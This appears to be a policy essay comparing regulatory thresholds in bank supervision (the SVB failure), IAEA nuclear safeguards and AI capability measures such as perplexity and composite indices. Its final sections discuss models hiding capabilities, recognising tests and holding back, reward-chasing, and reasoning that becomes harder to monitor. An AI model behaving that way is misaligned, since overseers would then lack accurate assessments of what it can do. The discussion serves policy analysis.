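None of the five measures that set a bank's category directly captured SVB's weaknesses. The bank had grown very fast, relied on uninsured deposits from one industry, and put its customers' money into securities that would lose value if interest rates rose. A regulator could have lowered the $75 billion threshold a good deal without moving SVB out of category IV.

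### Was the lighter tier to blame?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review on April 28, seven weeks after the failure. It blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who did not see how vulnerable the bank had become and did too little about the weaknesses they found. It also blamed the 2019 changes. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

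The liquidity rule is the best evidence that the lighter tier mattered. Before 2019, a bank of SVB's size had to meet at least a reduced version of the liquidity coverage ratio. The review estimated that SVB would have failed the full version, with about 9% too few liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% too few in February 2023. SVB would have had to hold more cash, or explain to its supervisors why it did not, while it still had time to raise capital calmly. Steele (2023), a law-review article on the Federal Reserve's policy during the pandemic, argues that tailoring as practiced then was "fundamentally deregulatory" and that regulators should instead ensure that large banks can withstand a wide range of dangers, including emerging ones.

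The other duties would probably have done less. In the Federal Reserve's main stress scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell, which would have raised the value of SVB's securities. The rule on unrealized losses applies only to securities a bank might sell, and most of SVB's losses were on those it planned to keep. Even a bank that met the liquidity ratio could hardly have survived withdrawals on this scale, since the ratio is based on withdrawals over a bad month and SVB's customers tried to take out most of their money in two days.

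Supervisors also knew about many of SVB's problems without these rules. In late 2021 they told the bank of six problems with how it managed liquidity, including its plans for finding cash in an emergency. They lowered their rating of its management in the summer of 2022, and in November they formally criticized its handling of interest-rate risk. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Nobody forced it to fix them in time. On this evidence, a lower threshold would have given supervisors more reports about a bank they already knew was in trouble.

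Officials have drawn different lessons from the same events. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, who wants higher thresholds, commissioned an independent review. 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛* reports that this review found examiners had been slow to act after they discovered the risks. Each review suits the policy of the official who ordered it. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* rejects any blame on the 2018 reform and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses, but most other banks survived the same increases.

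The two explanations are harder to separate than either side suggests. A shift in supervisory policy accompanied the lighter rules. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, quotes passages of the review saying that this shift "impeded effective supervision". Examiners who demand action are the natural backup when a threshold leaves a risky bank under light rules, but in this case the same policy had weakened both the rules and the supervision. Safeguards can therefore fail together even when they do not share a threshold, and moving the $100 billion line would have restored only the rules.

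### Fast growth and slow tiers

The tier system suits banks that grow slowly. Regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters before moving it up a tier, and the bank then gets more time to prepare for many of its new duties. For a bank growing by 5% a year, the delay does no harm, and averaging prevents one unusual quarter from changing its duties. But SVB nearly doubled in size during 2021. It also got a new team of examiners when it joined the group of large banks that February, and that team did not issue its first ratings until August 2022.

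France's five-year delay for firms that reach 50 employees has the same weakness, but a French firm with 60 employees is unlikely to endanger anyone during the delay. An AI developer could outgrow a tier faster than SVB did, because it can go from having no large model to having a very large one in a single training run. Averaging and long grace periods would therefore work badly in AI rules. Developers also need them less than banks do, because they plan a run's compute in advance.

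Tiering also made the rules harder to follow. Banks and examiners have to track five measures, work out which category a bank falls into, and apply a different version of each duty in each category. The old system was not simple either. A staff note by the Federal Reserve (2018) describes four overlapping classifications of large banks, and the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* finds that policymakers set bank thresholds law by law and regulation by regulation. According to that report, a single asset line is objective, transparent and hard to game, but a bank's duties jump suddenly when it crosses the line. The 2019 framework made each jump smaller but gave regulators more numbers to keep up to date.

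### Raising and indexing the lines

In 2019 the regulators decided not to adjust the dollar thresholds automatically. They expected automatic adjustment to add complexity and uncertainty, and promised periodic reviews instead, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Banking Agencies Finalize Tailoring of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Capital and Liquidity*. Seven years later the thresholds had not changed, although prices had risen and the economy had grown considerably. A bank that grew only as fast as the economy could have moved into a stricter category without becoming riskier.

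After SVB failed, policy first moved toward stricter rules. The Federal Reserve signaled an overhaul of rules for medium-sized banks, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. A proposal that summer would have raised the affected companies' capital requirements by an estimated 16%, but regulators never finalized it in that form.

By September 2026 the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the lines. According to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, some of the duties that start at $100 billion would instead start at about $150 billion, and the $700 billion line would rise to about $960 billion. Both increases are supposed to follow nominal GDP growth, but the first is 50% and the second is 37%. A 37% increase would put the lower line at $137 billion.

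Four banks close to $700 billion in assets, including U.S. Bancorp and Capital One, would have more room to grow, as would Zions and Western Alliance, which are below $100 billion. Pinnacle Financial, which is slightly above $100 billion, might have fewer duties. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) had earlier estimated that American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business would be among the biggest beneficiaries.

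Banks say that crossing the $100 billion line costs up to tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reports, many times what Alvero and colleagues estimated for the $50 billion line. The gap may partly reflect the different lines and years, but banks also have a reason to quote a high figure.

The thresholds also affect mergers, since buying another bank can put the buyer over a threshold in one step. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years. Higher thresholds would let these banks judge a merger on its merits. Critics of consolidation reply that more mergers would reduce competition and increase systemic risk, which the thresholds are meant to control.

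The Federal Reserve can change only the thresholds it set itself. Congress set the $100 billion threshold for stress tests and the general $250 billion threshold in law. If the Federal Reserve raises its own threshold for liquidity and reporting rules to $150 billion and Congress does nothing, a bank with $120 billion in assets will still face stress tests but not those rules. The single threshold at $100 billion would unintentionally become two, at $100 billion and $150 billion. In September, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) described a bill from Senator Katie Britt that would add to the push in Congress to index bank thresholds.

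SVB, with $211 billion in assets, would also have crossed a $150 billion line, but some months later, and it had little time even under the lower line.

On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was still developing its proposal. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the proposal would update the dollar thresholds in rules that the Federal Reserve alone controls, some of which have not changed in four decades, and then index them every five years.

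Indexing suits bank assets because regulators can use nominal GDP, a published series, to estimate how much a dollar threshold has shrunk relative to the economy. It corrects only for that drift, not for other changes in risk, such as uninsured depositors becoming able to empty a bank in two days. Training compute has no comparable series, and its threshold would need to fall as algorithms improve but rise as training runs grow.

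## Nuclear material: different amounts for different duties

American bank regulators replaced one threshold with several tiers, but each tier still triggers a bundle of duties. International nuclear rules instead set separate amounts of plutonium and uranium for two duties, using figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear energy to weapons. One set of amounts determines how heavily a country should guard its material, and the other determines how large a loss IAEA inspectors must be able to detect. For plutonium, the inspectors' figure is four times the amount that calls for the strictest guarding.

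### Two sets of figures

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that is rich in a suitable isotope, usually uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when the share is 20% or more.

The IAEA's recommendations for guarding nuclear material (physical protection) sort it into three categories, with the strictest security for Category I. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces these categories in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations. The inspections, called safeguards, instead use the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

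The categories below are for material that has not been in a reactor, and the uranium rows count only the isotope named.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g | Over 15 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g | Over 15 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg | Over 15 g | 25 kg |
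| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg | 75 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more | 75 kg |

Guards have to stop thieves, who might take some of the material they need from one site and the rest from another. Category I therefore starts well below a significant quantity, and even 16 grams of plutonium needs some protection.

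Inspectors watch the government itself, which may employ the guards. They compare a country's records with their own measurements to look for missing material. The significant quantity, which includes an allowance for what a bomb-maker would lose in manufacturing, helps determine how much checking inspectors do. It does not determine whether a country must accept inspections, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities.

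A store that holds 3 kg of plutonium is in Category I and needs the strictest guarding, yet it holds less than half of one significant quantity. If the rules for guarding and inspection both used 8 kg, the country could guard the store more lightly. If both used 2 kg, inspectors would have to rule out much smaller losses everywhere. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, says that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often. At that rate, a figure of 2 kg would mean inspecting about four times as often.

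Three such stores would together hold 9 kg, more than a significant quantity, and a government could combine them. The IAEA's older criteria set inspection goals for each facility separately. Since the early 2000s, the agency has increasingly planned inspections for each country as a whole, taking into account the ways its government could collect enough material for a bomb.

Measurement error is another reason inspectors can't simply adopt the guards' figure. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a critique for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, describe a hypothetical fuel plant that processes 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operators can measure that residue only to within 10%. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kg a year and approaches 8 kg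 after about five years. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment. Guards don't have this problem because they need to know only that the plant has more than 2 kg.

Inspectors use a separate scale for timing, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. Under its older criteria, inspectors had to be able to detect a diversion sooner if the material could be converted faster.

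### Mixed, diluted and radioactive material

The protection categories depend on the type of material, its enrichment and its mass. For example, 12 kg of uranium-235 is in Category I if the uranium is enriched to 90%, Category II at 15% and Category III at 5%. The 2023 chip rule similarly set a lower limit on processing performance for the densest chips.

A site could also hold several materials, each just below its own limit. American rules deal with this by adding them together, as the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* indicates by applying Category I to materials "in any combination". Cochran and Paine quote the formula, which covers uranium only if it is highly enriched:

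weighted total = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

The strictest security rules, Category I, apply from a weighted total of 5 kg, with each kilogram of plutonium counted as 2.5 kg. A site with 2 kg of uranium-235 and 1.5 kg of plutonium is below the Category I limit for each material, but its weighted total is 5.75 kg, so the Category I rules apply.

Radioactivity has been a less reliable reason to adjust security. American and international rules used to allow much lighter security for "self-protecting" material, meaning material that would give a person standing a meter away a dose of one sievert per hour. In the Belfer Center's *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?*, the nuclear-security scholar Matthew Bunn explains that this much radiation wouldn't stop thieves who didn't care about their own health. Stopping them during the theft would take many tens of sieverts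 per hour. The US Energy Department now allows lighter security only if the radiation would probably disable thieves before they finished, and the IAEA advises countries to be careful about relying on radiation for protection.

Regulators disagree more about dilution. In 2014 the NRC's staff proposed much lighter security for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that made up less than 20% of a mixture's weight. Bunn objected that a group able to build a bomb could probably also separate the material first, since that is easier. The NRC had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s about fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium.

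The more attributes a scheme includes, the more differently two regulators can classify the same material. In August 2002, 1,200 armed troops guarded 48 kg of highly enriched uranium on its way from a Serbian research institute to the airport. International rules put it in Category I. Under the Energy Department's scheme, which also considers how easily someone could make a bomb from the material's form, it would have been in Category III and needed hardly any security.

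Safeguards treat the same properties differently. Plutonium in used reactor fuel keeps its 8 kg figure no matter how radioactive the fuel is, because a government can build shielded plants to extract it. Radioactivity affects only the timing. Inspectors can stop tracking material in waste if nobody could practicably recover it.

### Decades without a change

Separate thresholds can go out of date too. Cochran and Paine trace the significant quantities to a 1967 United Nations document. The IAEA's advisers recommended detection goals in 1977 as "provisional guidelines", according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency published the uranium figures in its first glossary in 1980 and still uses them. The protection categories have hardly changed either, according to *Should INFCIRC/225/Rev.3 Categorization of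 Nuclear Material Be Revised?*, which dates the IAEA's first guidance to 1972.

Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut its figures for plutonium and uranium-233 from 8 kg to 1 kg, and its figure for highly enriched uranium from 25 kg of uranium-235 to 3 kg. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reportedly used 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still have produced a one-kiloton explosion. American designers had tested bombs with even less in 1951. Cochran and Paine also argued that the figure should be well below the minimum for a bomb, since a country can divert material from several places.

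The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. "They set the benchmarks," he said of the member states, which preferred the higher figures partly to limit costs. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought that lower figures could easily double this. An executive in the plutonium-fuel industry complained that every plant would need new instruments and said that nobody had ever diverted material from a site under safeguards.

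Weapons experts disagreed about lowering the figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, favoured 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed any reduction because it wasn't clear that terrorists could match the skill of professional designers. His objection fits the guarding rules better, since they are meant to stop terrorists and already start at 2 kg. Safeguards apply to governments, including some with large nuclear industries, so the critics have the stronger case on safeguards. That doesn't show that 1 kg is the right figure, because a country would find it difficult to build its first bomb with so little plutonium. The Energy Department, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg.

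*Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) finds Cochran and Paine's criticism convincing but still defends the significant quantity as a reference point that governments have agreed on. It mainly objects to misuse of the figure. An Israeli official had said that Iran's 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. Dividing 100 kg by the 25 kg significant quantity gives four, but the 25 kg counts only uranium-235. Iran's stock contained 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one significant quantity.

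If Cochran and Paine are right about the 1951 tests, the plutonium figure was too high from the start, and drift did not cause the error. The IAEA kept the figure because lowering it would be expensive for the governments that pay for inspections. Even so, countries did not have to guard plutonium less strictly to match the figure, and the store with 3 kg stayed in Category I throughout.

### The 20% line that both systems share

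The two systems share one threshold, 20% enrichment. Both apply much lighter rules to uranium below it, so an error in that threshold affects both guarding and inspections.

Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces the 20% limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was planning to supply uranium to research reactors abroad, and Hafstad had to decide what was safe to export. He considered uranium enriched to 10% safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20%, he considered it safe only if no country held more than a certain mass, about 31 kg at 20%. Reactors could run on the 20% fuel without much loss of performance, and the limit on mass kept the risk down. The United States soon abandoned the mass limit, but the 20% enrichment limit remained in use.

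A significant quantity of uranium just below 20% is now about 375 kg, twelve times Hafstad's limit. The difference mattered less while commercial power reactors used fuel below 5%. Many planned small reactors need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, known as HALEU. Ten tonnes of uranium at 19.75% contain almost two tonnes of uranium-235 but stay in Category II, while 25 kg at 20% are in Category I.

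A June 2024 article in *Science* concluded that HALEU can be used directly to make nuclear weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, published a rebuttal. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons and nonproliferation agency, said in a statement that both sides recommended that it assess the risk. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency was finalizing plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

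*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes strict guarding for HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235. Lyman co-wrote the *Science* article but also cites American national laboratory reports that call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical, though not impossible. The proposal would correct only the guarding rules. Inspectors would still use a figure of 75 kg and assume that a country needs at least three months to make bomb parts.

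The IAEA already has a measure without a jump at 20%. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it calculates "effective kilograms" by multiplying the weight by the square of the enrichment. By this measure, 100 kg of uranium counts as 3.96 effective kilograms at 19.9% and 4.04 at 20.1%. The ten-tonne store would count as about 390.

### Compute has no critical mass

Legislators could set the threshold for each AI duty as the nuclear rules do, by considering what the duty is meant to prevent and what burden a lower threshold would impose. The duties to protect a model from theft and to report an accident could start at different amounts of training compute. But if all the thresholds measured training compute, a distilled model could fall below all of them, much as HALEU gets lighter treatment under both nuclear systems.

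Plutonium and highly enriched uranium each have a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions, and no comparable minimum is known for training compute. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues give a critical mass of about 28 kg for uranium enriched to 90% and 400 kg for uranium enriched to 20%, with the same neutron reflector in both cases. Better designs reduce the amount a bomb needs, but there is a limit, and the dispute over how much plutonium is needed is about figures between 1 and 8 kg.

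Inspectors can also measure plutonium years after a country produced it, but they cannot measure the compute used in a training run after it has finished. One reason for guarding small amounts of plutonium so strictly is that material from two stores can be added together, whereas two weak AI models do not combine into a strong one in the same way.

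## Capability scores as a replacement for training compute

Testers can measure what a finished model does regardless of whether its developer relied on a huge training run, a better algorithm or another model's outputs. A capability test could therefore catch a distilled model that falls below every compute threshold. Legislators could keep a single shared threshold and base it on a capability score. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about which score would work best for limiting AI development, and both published figures they had kept secret.

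### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' models and setting shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

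log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. The log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". They measure it after pre-training, and lower is better.

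OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

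Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

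These limits would be promises between companies, but they resemble a legal threshold that triggers one very heavy duty, to stop. Developers could also reach them sooner than expected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. From there, its models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

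Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and complicates comparisons between the companies (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). If a second model splits the four-token passage into five tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability, 0.01, its log-perplexity is 0.92 instead of 1.15, although it predicted the passage no better. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this, for example by dividing by characters instead of tokens. A shared test would still need text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI's own trend may also have flaws. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, and that the company tested the models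 on only a small amount of text.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his company's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The table gives some figures from his post, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of finished models, and a higher score is better.

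| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' loss figures are not comparable with each other, but each company's own figures show the problem. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and so does not affect the loss. California's compute threshold does count reinforcement learning, so perplexity would be worse in this respect. Like compute thresholds, perplexity also fails to reflect the benefit of long reasoning.

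The relationship between loss and test scores also changes over time. When OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster in 2026, scores on the public version of the index did not accelerate as much. To explain the gap, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this hypothesis is right, two models with the same loss could perform quite differently when users let them work at length.

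Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pre-training, add a second training objective, or use test text formatted differently from the training data. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because later training could make up for the damage and customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, it could lower the finished model's test scores only by selling a worse product or lying.

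Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pre-trained model is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that a developer could trivially game it on purpose. A legal threshold would give developers a reason to do so. One of the main arguments for using training compute was that cutting it normally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could worsen a model's perplexity, which is calculated from its loss, without weakening the model.

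Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers toward heavy reinforcement learning on small models. Nvidia responded similarly to the 2022 chip rule by slowing the links between its chips but keeping their processing speed. Kaplan believes heavy reinforcement learning is riskier because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of misbehavior in four Claude models that entered later training at the same time. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with lower scores meaning less misbehavior.

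Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and the largest, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behavior. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. It remains unclear which kind of training is more dangerous. Still, he is right more broadly that limiting only one stage of training gives developers a reason to put more effort into the others.

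### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Kaplan proposes instead to keep loss as an early warning and add a composite test score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The best-known composite score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch calculates it with item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. In its basic form, the method assumes that each model has a capability C and each test has a difficulty D:

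expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model one unit above a test's difficulty should score about 73%, and a model one unit below should score about 27%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. We can then compare the scores of two models that never took the same test, provided other models took tests from both models' sets. Epoch converts the results to a more convenient scale, on which leading models scored about 150 in 2025.

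A capability index such as ECI reflects everything that went into a finished model, including reinforcement learning and distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using such an index in regulation. Under one of its proposals, the government would require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. The government would then adjust these percentages as index scores changed.

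A single capability score combines very different abilities, so it can hide a model's strength in one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests, and a model performs at a level of 140 on nine of them and 170 on the tenth, which covers hacking. Its overall score would be about 143, so a security duty that started at 150 would not apply to it, even though it performs at 170 on hacking.

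The scores are also uncertain. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. Nobody could say with confidence whether that model exceeded a threshold of 155. Legislators would also have to specify whose index they meant. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organization, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

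### What tests can miss

A developer can measure loss only after pre-training, and a composite score only when the model is nearly finished, which is too late to trigger a duty to protect the model from theft. Anthropic was already using its November model internally, and that model scored 6.9 points higher than the company's best public model. Outside testers may take even longer. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all.

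Kaplan suggests that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test models before release, and that developers wait some days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues propose a much longer wait, letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An auditor could check compliance with that rule using the date training finished rather than a capability score.

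Tests also stop being informative when models become too good at them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Even without such errors, the formula for composite scores implies that the same improvement in capability raises a test score less near the top. A model whose capability rises from the test's difficulty level to one unit above it gains 23 percentage points, but one that rises from four units above to five gains only about one.

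A composite index can avoid this problem if somebody keeps adding harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that this is becoming difficult. METR had to add tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones. Because it rates a task by how long human testers need to finish it, longer tasks make the tests slower and more expensive to prepare.

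A model's score also depends on how testers run it. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but tested OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, and some of that three-point gap may come from the settings. A law would have to specify how long a model may work on each task and which tools it may use. Under tight limits, the test would miss models that become dangerous when they run for hours, while generous limits would make testing expensive. Users can also give an open model better tools after its release, which its original score would not reflect.

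Developers can raise a score by training for the test. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A test of mostly checkable problems will therefore overstate a model's general capability. For a legal threshold, overstating capability is safer than understating it, because the error puts duties on a model that may not need them.

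A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid low scores on skills such as coding, because customers pay for those skills. Few customers pay for expertise in biological weapons, so a developer could train a model to fail questions on that subject without losing much revenue. This would make the model safer if it removed the knowledge, but not if someone could recover the knowledge with a little fine-tuning.

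A model might also underperform without its developer wanting it to. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they might have more than the company believes. It also warns that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as their perplexity falls. If so, test scores will become less reliable for the most capable models, which are the most important ones for a threshold to catch.

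### Separate thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies' own safety frameworks use a separate threshold for each danger instead of one general score. OpenAI's April 2025 framework assessed biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement separately. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and the company's August report discusses separate thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Under this approach, the hypothetical model that is unusually good at hacking would trigger a hacking threshold regardless of its average score.

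The frameworks of 2025 sometimes attached several safeguards to one threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it strengthened both its protection against theft and its filters against misuse. Anthropic's threshold for AI research called for the stronger security but not the filters. OpenAI's framework made a similar distinction. This division made sense because a thief could exploit either kind of capability, while filters on customers' questions do little about how a company uses a model in its own research. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since, so its safeguards may no longer be paired this way.

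It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires overall progress in capabilities to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR found that Anthropic's progress on AECI from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra, who works at METR and was giving a personal view, thinks it already has.

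Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A threshold for the speed of progress also requires more from an index than a threshold for capability. An index can show whether a model is above 150 as long as it ranks models correctly. But to show whether progress has become twice as fast, a one-point gain has to mean the same at 180 as at 130, and small errors matter more. Suppose a developer's best score rises from 150 to 160 in one year and to 180 in the next, so the speed of progress appears to double. If each of the three scores could be off by up to two points, progress in the second year could have been anywhere from about 1.1 to 4 times as fast as in the first.

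Even separate thresholds can fail together. The same staff usually run a company's tests for biology, hacking and AI research, often with similar settings. If they don't give the model enough time or the right tools, or if it holds back whenever it recognizes a test, all of its scores may be too low at once. As in the earlier illustration with five duties, even a partly shared cause makes it far more likely that all the thresholds fail at the same time.

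### What a better score would change

If dozens of laws and duties depend on one number, there are two good reasons to prefer a well-maintained composite score to training compute or perplexity. The score would not become a less accurate proxy just because algorithms improved, whereas Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. Developers would also usually have to give up something valuable to lower their score.

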